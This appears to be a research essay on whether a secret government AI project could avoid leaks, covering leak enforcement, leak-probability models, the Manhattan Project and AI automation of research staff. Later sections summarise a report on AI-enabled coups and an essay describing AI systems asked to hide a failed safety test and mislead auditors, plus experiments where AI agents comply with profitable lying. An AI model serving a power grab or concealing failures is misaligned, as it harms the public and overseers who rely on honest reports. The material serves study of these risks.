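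Some prosecutions fit this pattern. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, gave notebooks containing highly classified information to his biographer. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation. James Cartwright, another retired general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI in an investigation of leaks about a cyberattack on Iran, and Obama pardoned him before sentencing. Manning and Winner, by contrast, went to prison for years. But two lenient outcomes don't prove Pozen's theory, because Petraeus's biographer did not publish the secrets and a conversation with a reporter is harder to prove than a transfer of documents.

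The two explanations lead to different predictions for a secret AI project. If agencies punish few leakers because they can't identify them, a short access list and complete records should make punishment much more likely. If agencies tolerate leaks they find useful, better records will make little difference for senior people whose superiors welcome their disclosures. The project's leaders might want to publicize a success to win funding or impress a rival state. They would have much less reason to reveal an accident or an abuse, so leaks from the top could make the project known without exposing the problems a conscientious engineer would want to reveal.

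Monitoring would also miss some well-informed people. A 2015 *USA Today* story about a secret surveillance program at the Drug Enforcement Administration drew on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, according to POGO. People who have left the government no longer use its networks. A former CIA official told POGO that colleagues blamed many leaks during the first Trump administration on the House Intelligence Committee. The 2012 policy doesn't cover that committee.

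### Enforcement since 2025

The second Trump administration has pursued senior people over leaks more openly than Pozen's account would suggest. In March 2025, Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a leak inquiry that could use polygraphs, and the following month two of Hegseth's senior aides lost their jobs, CBS News reported. The aides said unnamed Pentagon officials had slandered them. In July 2026, the Pentagon and the Justice Department set up a joint task force to find and prosecute leakers, according to WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026).

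The press has also faced legal pressure. Gosztola cites a count of 19 subpoenas and other legal orders to journalists or news outlets since January 2025, most of them from leak investigations. Courts have set some limits. In November 2026, a federal appeals court told the government to narrow its demand for journalists' LinkedIn data in one leak case.

Prosecutors have also pursued famous former officials. In October 2026 they accused former FBI director James Comey of disclosing national defense information in 2016, according to Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak*. Trump's former national security adviser John Bolton pleaded guilty to retaining national defense information after sending secrets to relatives, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*. Bolton's case did not involve a leak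 to the press.

All this has probably made leaking riskier for senior officials. An active three-star general who loses his job is a warning to his colleagues. If the effect lasts, it would strengthen premise 2 where the earlier record supported it least.

There are reasons to doubt that the crackdown has changed behavior much so far. According to the Pentagon, Sylvia started talking to reporters in the fall of 2025, months after the department had authorized polygraphs and removed Hegseth's aides. The stockpile stories appeared about a month after the joint task force began work. We don't know how many other leaks the crackdown prevented, but the leaks that did happen came from people who had every reason to know about it.

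Enforcement still seems selective. Comey and Bolton are both prominent critics of Trump, so their cases may frighten the president's opponents more than loyal officials. The public learned about Sylvia's failed polygraphs from an official who spoke to reporters anonymously. Some attorneys think this disclosure may have broken privacy law, according to CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*. Both patterns fit Pozen's theory, in which leaders punish disclosures that hurt them and keep making ones that help them.

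## How many people would know about a state AI project

Insider threat programs have so far been better at tracing leakers than at stopping them, so a government with a secret AI project has a strong reason to limit how many people know about it. People outside the technical team will also know, because the project needs buildings, electricity, money, legal advice and people to use what it produces.

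### Who would hold pieces of the secret

No government has published a staff list for such a project. The headcounts in this table are invented and add up to 500.

| Group | What they might know | People | Do federal insider threat programs cover them now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | How the AI works, what it can do and what has gone wrong | 250 | Only those with clearances |
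| Data center and chip staff | The project's size, location and power use | 80 | Only those with clearances |
| Security officers and monitoring analysts | Who works on the project and what is on their screens | 40 | Yes |
| Officials in agencies and the White House | Its purpose, cost and legal basis | 60 | Yes, except the president and vice president |
| Military and intelligence users | What the AI does in practice | 50 | Yes |
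| Members of Congress and their staff | Its budget and broad purpose | 20 | No |

About 150 of these people already work under federal programs. Most AI company staff hold no clearance, so most of the 330 technical staff would be new to these programs. The 20 people in Congress would remain outside them even if the whole project were classified.

Some of these groups would pose a greater risk to the project's secrecy than others. A budget official who couldn't explain how the AI works might still expose the project with one sentence to a reporter, while a technician who installs chips could probably reveal little more than where the project is.

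It could be hard to limit the number of officials who know about a state AI project. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required officials to create a classified process for testing AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency, two other agencies and the White House as taking part. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* adds that the national cyber director's office, which has a few dozen staff, is consulted at nearly every step of the order. Three days after the order, the president addressed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to 15 senior officials. Both policies were public, and a secret project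 could involve far fewer offices. But each agency that supplied money, electricity or legal authority would need at least a few people who knew why.

The project could also have many users. The Defense Department already runs commercial AI models on its classified networks, and Fortune (2026) describes a growing industry of smaller companies that help it do so securely. Thousands of the department's teams use a platform from one of these companies, Ask Sage. A project that only did research could avoid having users for a while. But a government that wanted military value from the project would eventually have to let some soldiers or intelligence analysts see what the AI could do, although they might not need to know where it came from.

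The number of people in Congress who would know is easier to limit. For the most sensitive special access programs, the law lets the defense secretary report only to the senior members of a few committees, which would cut the 20 people in the table to about eight.

### What would change if company research were classified

The government can't simply declare a company's research secret. The 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a contract with the company would usually be the first step. Nuclear weapons information is an exception and has its own law.

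Today, an engineer who tells a reporter about her company's unreleased model risks being fired and perhaps sued. If the government classified the model, the same conversation could be a crime under the Espionage Act. To keep working on the model, she would need a clearance and would have to sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. Federal rules on vetting, monitoring and insider threat programs would also apply to her and her company. She would have to take any safety concerns to someone authorized to hear classified information, such as an inspector general, rather than to an outside lawyer or researcher.

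At least one company, OpenAI, already has a team that makes sure employees have the clearances, briefings and government approvals they need for classified programs, according to its job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist*. The duties in another OpenAI advertisement include supporting insider threat and continuous evaluation programs and helping to build and accredit secure facilities.

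Citizenship would be a bigger obstacle than paperwork, because very few foreign employees could get a clearance. A nationality rule disrupted Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of its models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also stopped its own foreign employees from using the models, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at all US labs from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of the June executive order because industry objected.

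NSPM-11 directs agencies to protect advanced models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Stricter rules of this kind would reduce the number of people with access, but they would also push out project members who had done nothing wrong and who would still remember most of their work.

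If a government took over a company's main research effort and classified it, everyone who had worked on it would still know roughly how far it had progressed by then. They might also notice which old colleagues had stopped answering questions about their jobs.

### How AI companies watch their staff now

AI companies have their own reasons to prevent leaks. OpenAI has reportedly limited how many employees can see sensitive work such as new algorithms, a practice it calls "information tenting", and installed fingerprint scanners at its offices. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, says the company tightened security after concluding that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Information tenting is much like government compartmentation, except that the company can impose or lift the restrictions without asking the government.

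In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news story about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. The system identifies files or channels that contained the published information and shows who had access to them.

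This traces leaks much as the NSA's audit of who had printed Winner's document did, and it would have the same limits. If a channel has 200 members, all 200 are suspects unless another record narrows the list. It isn't clear whether the system has caught anyone. The Information relied on a single person familiar with the matter, so at least one person was still willing to talk about how OpenAI looks for leakers.

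The 2011 order's whistleblower exemption doesn't govern a company's search of its own unclassified messages, although other whistleblower laws might.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company said it used its own AI models to trace the device and identify the employee who planted it. Security footage from September showed an engineer near the room about six times, although he was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations.

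These are allegations, and the criminal complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. The case may have nothing to do with leaking to the press. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model).

The case still matters because it suggests that the number of people who could reveal a project may be larger than its access list. An employee with a hidden recorder can learn what everyone in a room says. A recorder also leaves no trace in the print logs and file records that most monitoring relies on. According to the complaint, the engineer had used a productivity tool several times to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, but many employees presumably do the same for ordinary reasons.

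DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Classification would have excluded this engineer almost automatically, since he is a Saudi national. But Manning, Snowden, Winner and Teixeira were all Americans, so a citizenship rule does little to prevent leaks to the press.

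### The September 2026 order and accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence", and leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord with the White House. Neither seems to impose new secrecy on AI companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications.

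The accord has more substance. Its signatories include the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
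- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three

Mascellino's account mentions no vetting of staff and no secrecy rules. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

If a state AI project followed the accord, more people would know about it. The checking team, the auditor and the board committee would all need a broad view of the project, including its failures, which a conscientious leaker would be most likely to reveal. Worried engineers could also take their concerns to these groups instead of a reporter. A government that cared mainly about secrecy could leave these groups out, since nothing obliges it to apply a voluntary accord to a classified project.

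### A simple model of leaks

The simplest way to connect the number of people with the chance of a leak is to assume that everyone has the same small probability of leaking each year and that they act independently. If *N* people know the secret, *p* is each person's yearly probability of leaking and *t* is the number of years, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−*Npt*)

Each person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* people stay silent for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), which is close to exp(−*Npt*) when *p* is small. The expected number of leaks is *Npt*.

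If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, a project of 500 people would have a 78% chance of at least one leak over three years, and a project of 50 would have a 14% chance. Halving *p* in the larger project, perhaps through better monitoring, would reduce its chance to 53%. Halving its staff would have the same effect, because the formula depends only on the product of *p* and the number of people. Monitoring would have to make each person ten times less likely to leak to match a cut from 500 people to 50.

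The chance of a leak depends as much on how long the project must stay secret as on how many people know about it. With 500 people, a leak becomes more likely than not after about 17 months. With 50, that takes almost 14 years, and the project might have finished by then. To keep the chance below 5% for three years, a government could tell at most 17 people.

Cutting the number to 50 people would also take more than replacing engineers. If AI replaced nine in ten of the imaginary project's technical staff, 33 would remain, along with the 170 officials, security staff, users and legislators. With those 203 people, the chance of a leak over three years would still be 46%.

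These results all depend on the assumed one-in-1,000 figure. The earlier calculation about monitoring assumed that one clearance holder in 100,000 leaks each year. At that rate, a group of 500 people would have only a 1.5% chance of at least one leak over three years. Members of a secret AI project would probably be more likely to leak than the average clearance holder, who may know nothing that would interest a reporter, but it is hard to know how much more likely.

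### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

One of the few published attempts to estimate *p* comes from David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. His purpose was to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, would need more people to keep quiet than is plausible. He used three real secrets that insiders had exposed:

- the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, which Snowden revealed after about six years
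- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after penicillin had become an effective cure
- unsound forensic science at the FBI, which a scientist there exposed about six years after the bureau had evidence of it

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He used the number of people involved to calculate the lowest value of *p* consistent with that assumption. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's whole staff of 30,000, which gives about four in a million a year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people, gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500, gives about 245 in a million, or one in 4,100.

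The table shows what these estimates imply over three years, using the simple formula above.

| Yearly probability per person | 5,000 people | 500 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 245,000 (Grimes's lowest) | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 (the rate assumed earlier for clearance holders) | 14% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 4,100 (Grimes's highest) | 97% | 31% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 78% | 14% |

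The one-in-1,000 assumption is about four times Grimes's highest estimate and more than 200 times his lowest. Uncertainty about *p* therefore matters more than whether a project has 500 people or 50. The table also shows that cutting staff helps less when a leak is almost certain anyway. At one in 1,000, the secret will probably still come out after a cut from 5,000 people to 500, and most of the benefit comes from the cut from 500 to 50.

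Grimes concluded that real conspiracies probably stay secret because few people know about them, rather than because each person is especially unlikely to talk. This supports the idea that automation could protect a secret. But his numbers are a weak basis for predicting whether a particular project would stay secret.

Three cases are a small sample, and all three came out. Secrets that lasted can't appear in such a study, so it may overestimate how often people leak. Grimes acknowledged this, but thought his generous headcounts lowered the estimates by more than this raised them. Most NSA employees presumably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 of them did, the estimate would be 100 times higher, at about one in 2,400. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, because the researchers published some of their results in medical journals.

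His formula also has a mathematical flaw. He used 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the probability of at least one leak in a year, in place of *Np*, the expected number of leaks in a year. The probability can never exceed one, so even a secret shared by the whole world would have only a 63% chance of coming out within a year. For 500 people and a *p* of one in 1,000, his version gives a 69% chance of a leak within three years instead of 78%. The flaw makes almost no difference for 50 people. For a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people, he calculated that exposure would be 95% likely after 3.7 years. Using *Np* shortens that to 1.8 years, so correcting the flaw strengthens his case against huge conspiracies.

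A second problem is more relevant to automation. When Grimes let the number of conspirators fall over time, the chance of exposure he calculated rose to a peak and then declined. In one example with 5,000 people, it peaked at 38% after 29 years. But the chance that a secret has come out by a given date can't fall over time, because a leak can't be undone. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), instead adds up the risk over the whole period.

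In Grimes's example, people left the pool by dying, but an engineer who loses her job to an AI system still knows what she learned on the project. Suppose a project starts with 500 people and replaces 450 of them with AI systems after a year. If only current staff could leak, the chance of a leak over three years would be 45%. If former staff remained as likely to leak as before, it would be 78%. Former staff might be more likely to leak than before, because they may resent losing their jobs and they no longer use the project's monitored computers. Automation therefore reduces the chance of a leak most if the government never brings the extra people into the project.

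### Where the model could be wrong

Some people are more likely to leak than others, as a disillusioned researcher and a loyal security officer would be expected to differ. If one person in a hundred had a 10% chance of leaking each year and everyone else had none, the average would still be one in 1,000, and the chance of a leak within three years would fall only slightly, to 73% for 500 people and 12% for 50. But about 60% of the 50-person projects would contain no potential leaker, compared with fewer than 1% of the 500-person projects. Managers who could recognize potential leakers would find it much easier to build a small team without any, but vetting records, as we have seen, are little help in identifying people who leak from conscience.

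**Leaks may be more likely when the secret is graver.** The philosophy paper *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which holds that a conspiracy is likely to break down if its members have little to lose and much to gain by exposing it. The paper uses Snowden as an example of someone who had a lot to lose but saw a greater benefit in leaking. Staff on a secret AI project would also face prison for leaking, but some might come to believe that a leak would prevent a disaster.

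Such a belief could also spread through the team at once, so people would no longer be acting independently. If 50 people each had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking in an ordinary year, the chance of a leak that year would be 0.5%. If they all learned that their managers had covered up a serious accident, and each person's chance rose to one in 100, the chance of a leak that year would be 39%. The secrets that most deserved public attention might therefore be the hardest to keep. But people who have invested years in a project often find reasons to excuse it.

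**How much a leak reveals depends on the leaker's access.** The model assumes that any leak ends the secrecy. Compartments make many leaks less serious because most people can reveal only their own part of the project, though a systems administrator like Snowden may be able to reveal all the parts. A heavily automated project would have fewer people, each probably overseeing more of the work, so leaks could become rarer but reveal more.

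A leaker without documents may also need someone to confirm the story. Suppose again that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year. If a reporter would publish only with two independent sources, the chance of publication over three years would be 44% with 500 people and only 1% with 50. Keeping the staff small would therefore protect a secret much better against leaks without documents than against a single leaker with convincing ones.

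**Leakers are easier to identify in a smaller group.** With 50 suspects instead of 500, investigators can question everyone and follow up each false alarm. Staff would know this, and if it made each of them half as likely to leak, the 50-person project's chance of a leak would fall from 14% to 7%. The effect would be weakest on people like Snowden, who expect to be identified and leak anyway.

### The Manhattan Project as a check

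The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a huge project that stayed secret. It employed nearly 130,000 people in mid-1944, most of them construction workers. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, the model would predict about 130 leaks a year. Yet most Americans first heard of the project on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

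Keeping information in compartments explains much of the difference. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know what their own jobs required and nothing more. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women adjusted the controls of machines that separated uranium without knowing what the machines were for. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose.

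No reliable count exists of the people who understood they were building a bomb, but 1,000 is a convenient figure for a rough test. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, the secret would have had only a 5% chance of lasting three years. Each person's yearly chance of exposing it was therefore probably lower than one in 1,000, unless far fewer people understood.

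A modern state AI project might lack the conditions that helped keep the Manhattan Project secret. The United States was at war, many of the staff feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and newspapers mostly complied with a government request not to mention atomic research. Even so, Army security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached people who weren't entitled to it. In March 1944, *The Cleveland Press* published a story about the secret laboratory town of Los Alamos, New Mexico, and speculated about what the scientists were making. But hardly anyone outside the project pieced the leaked information together or was free to print it.

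The secret held much less well against espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and several others passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, without help from an insider, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Outsiders could notice a state AI project in a similar way if well-known researchers stopped publishing, or if there were a very large data center with no obvious customer, which replacing staff with AI would not hide.

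## What happens when AI systems replace staff

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI systems will replace many of the people who have access. This wouldn't hide a large data center, but far fewer people might need to know what it was for. The fullest case for the premise is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The report is about how a small group could seize power, but much of its reasoning also applies to keeping secrets.

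### Why leaders have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to obey, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going, so power is spread among many people who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI systems better than the best human experts would remove this dependence, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to that leader.

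A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI systems to themselves. If those systems could design weapons, the group could develop them "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". The group wouldn't run short of labor either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if the system was as efficient as the human brain.

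In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want to give it ethical rules beyond obeying the law, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. The system then follows legal but unethical instructions that a human engineer might have refused or told someone about.

Partial automation might be enough for a coup and still leave a real chance of a leak. A leader who has replaced 90% of an army with robots may no longer care what the remaining soldiers think, but a secret project that has replaced 90% of its staff still needs everyone who remains to keep quiet.

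Forethought's argument also depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. Forethought expects automation to happen gradually, and expects pressure on developers to make AI systems follow the law and not just their leaders. To prevent coups, it recommends more government oversight of AI projects and sharing information about what their systems can do. Both measures would mean that more people know about a project. A government with advanced AI could still choose to involve many people.

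### Whether the remaining staff would know less or more

Forethought's argument is about access, since a person the project never hires can't see its files. *AIs as Whistleblowers* (2026), an essay on Substack, raises a separate problem, that the people who still work at AI companies may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognize misconduct. The essay gives this as one reason why AI systems at those companies should report it.

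The essay's main example is an AI agent asked to make a training pipeline more efficient. While reading the code, it opens a permissions file and finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It then discovers that the employee who gave it the task granted that access and turned off the alerts for unauthorized access. A human engineer doing this work might have found the same file, but if an agent does it, the human may see only a message that the pipeline now runs faster.

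The essay includes no measurements of how much understanding people lose, and the effect probably varies with the kind of misconduct. Noticing a suspicious permission takes detailed knowledge, but anyone can understand an order to hide a failed safety test. Automation could still hide that order, because it could be given to an AI system instead of a person. In another example, an employee asks an AI system to leave a failed test out of an incident report, and later to prepare misleading answers for an outside audit. In the past, a manager who wanted this done might have needed the help of a subordinate, who would have become a witness.

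However, each remaining person may see more of the project. An engineer who used to write one part of the software may now supervise agents working on ten parts, which would give her a broader but less detailed view. She might learn enough about the project's purpose and main results to expose its existence, but have trouble proving that anyone had tampered with a particular test.

In the imaginary project introduced at the start, 1,000 people had access. Of these, 300 understood what the project was for, and one in a hundred of those 300 might leak. The table shows what could happen if AI took over 800 of the jobs.

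| Project | People with access | People who understand | Chance that at least one might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 300 | 95% |
| After automation, with 30% still understanding | 200 | 60 | 45% |
| After automation, with 10% understanding | 200 | 20 | 18% |
| After automation, with 60% understanding | 200 | 120 | 70% |
| After automation, with everyone understanding | 200 | 200 | 87% |

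The last column is the chance that the staff includes a potential leaker, not the chance that a leak happens.

Even if all 200 remaining staff understood the whole project, fewer people would understand it than before. A smaller cut might not reduce that number. If AI replaced half of the 1,000 people and 60% of the rest understood the project, 300 people would still understand it. The objection is therefore strongest against moderate automation and gets weaker as the staff shrinks.

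Restricting access is also a more reliable way to limit leaks than restricting understanding. Someone who was never admitted to a compartment can't easily get in, but an employee who already has a file she doesn't understand can learn what it means. She might ask an AI system on the project's own network, which could explain in a minute what once took a colleague an afternoon. Managers could restrict such questions, but that would make her worse at her job.

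### Whether people who see misconduct would still object

People might care less about misconduct if a machine carries it out. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, tested this with a game in which players report the roll of a die and can earn more money by lying.

The researchers first recruited 600 people to act as principals, who each gave instructions to either another person or one of three language models. The principals specified how strongly to favor profit over accuracy, and inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. Delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to people did. Earlier experiments had suggested two reasons: people are more willing to request profitable misconduct from an AI system, and AI systems are more likely to comply.

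Another 300 people acted as observers. They could pay their own money to flag a principal's instruction, which canceled the principal's gain and gave the benefit to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag an instruction the more unethical it was, but whether the agent was a human or an AI system made no difference. Principals who used AI had made more unethical requests, so observers flagged more of their instructions. When the researchers also accounted for how the agents had behaved, the extra flagging fully offset the additional harm from using AI.

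People in this experiment didn't excuse misconduct just because a machine would carry it out, which is encouraging. But they gave up little by flagging it, and flagging always had an effect, whereas an engineer who leaks a secret risks prison and can't be sure that anyone will stop the project.

The observers could also see the instruction and understand why it was wrong. Automation may remove these conditions. Suppose each person who sees a serious abuse has a one in 20 chance of reporting it. With 20 witnesses, the chance that someone reports it is 64%. With two, it is about 10%, even though each witness is just as likely to report it as before.

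### How much research AI does now

The best public evidence of automation in AI research comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

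In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni (2026) reported that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The difference between leading and full autonomy matters for a secret project because at least one person still knows about any task that is supervised.

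*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. Staff compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because Claude helped grade its own contribution, the 26% is best treated as a rough estimate.

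OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how often agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. That was double the rate in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

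AI agents are much better at some kinds of research work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. A secret project could perhaps do without a night shift watching its training runs, but it would still need good software engineers.

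People also provided most of the important ideas until recently. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights about training. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. At Anthropic, in a test using difficult moments from real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

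METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the effect on the pace of research at Anthropic by analyzing the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. These findings suggest that the agents are doing useful work, although they did not come from a controlled experiment.

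Automation can also stop knowledge from spreading among staff even when no one loses a job. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance has fallen, one team has stopped holding the sessions, and researchers post fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. An engineer who answers such questions learns what other teams are doing. If everyone asks an AI agent instead, fewer people will happen to learn enough to piece together the whole project.

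### How many researchers a project would need

None of these figures directly measures how many people an AI project could do without. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI, but an agent can run for eight hours without making progress. The number of staff a project could replace depends on how much a workday of agent time is worth compared with a researcher's workday.

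If that value is *v*, each researcher accounts for 1 + 5.7*v* workdays of output. A project that once needed 250 researchers would now need:

researchers = 250 / (1 + 5.7*v*)

This assumes that supervising the agents takes none of the researchers' time. The project needs 159 researchers if an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a researcher's, 65 if it is worth half, and 37 if the two are equal.

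Even at the last figure, the imaginary project of 500 would still have 287 people, including the 250 in other roles. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, the chance of at least one leak over three years would fall only from 78% to 58%.

Researchers seem to value agents highly. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. But giving up colleagues is easier in a survey than in real life, and the answers reflect how useful people find the agents more than how small a team could become.

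### Staff numbers at AI companies

AI companies don't appear to be shrinking. Tetley (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. Two unnamed people described the plan, and the company may have changed it since.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That number doesn't show whether the staff grew, but it is far larger than a tiny team running a research operation by itself. The company spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, so it has a strong financial reason to automate if it can.

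A company can do more of its research with AI and still hire. It may use the extra capacity to run more experiments, build more products or serve more customers, and it needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff as its revenue grows. So far, agents seem to have supplemented researchers more than replaced them.

A secret state AI project would have different incentives from a company, because it has no products to sell and every new employee is a risk to its secrecy. If better agents doubled the research each employee could do, a company might keep its staff and do more research, while a secret project could halve its staff instead. Commercial hiring is therefore weak evidence against premise 3. It does show that automation won't reduce staff by itself, so someone has to decide to keep the project small.

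### Staff cuts and AI in the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have been cutting staff and adopting AI at the same time, but it is hard to show that one caused the other. ODNI lost nearly half its employees between January 2025 and July 2026. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 positions at the CIA over several years, partly by hiring fewer people, and thousands more at other intelligence agencies. ODNI's leaders said its cuts were mainly meant to save money and reduce bureaucracy.

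Some agencies use AI for work that would once have given a person access to secrets. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said officials had used AI to look for sensitive material in files on the Kennedy assassination, which people had previously done by reading every page. Around the same time, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, said it had begun to circulate some reports produced entirely by AI.

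These examples show that AI can take over particular tasks, but they don't show that fewer people know a given secret. An agency may move staff who used to read files into other classified work. Many of those who left ODNI for their home agencies presumably kept their clearances and still remember the secrets they learned. The number of people with current access to secrets has also held steady for several years. However, the count leaves out the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, so it could miss a fall where AI is most useful.

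### People who leave take their knowledge with them

A government could avoid creating resentful former staff by not hiring people whom AI would later replace. This is realistic for a new project designed around AI agents, but much less so if the government takes over a company with thousands of employees.

Former staff's knowledge of the technology would go out of date. If research advances about twice as fast as it used to, as METR found for well-defined tasks at Anthropic, that knowledge may lose its value about twice as fast. But knowledge of misconduct doesn't lose its value in the same way. If managers hid a serious accident in January, an engineer they replaced in March could still reveal it years later.

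Managers could reduce resentment over lost jobs by moving staff to other work, paying them well or waiting for them to leave. This would use up some of the money the government saved through automation, but managers of a secret project may care more about secrecy than about saving on salaries. The threat of prosecution would probably also deter someone who is only annoyed about losing a job from leaking.

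### Physical work and human oversight

A project could automate much of its research and still need people to install the chips, repair the cooling and guard the building. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but acknowledges that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at every task.

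Physical workers matter less for leaks than their numbers suggest, because most of them would have access without understanding.

The need for human oversight is a stronger objection to premise 3, because overseers have to understand the work. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. They also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July 2026.

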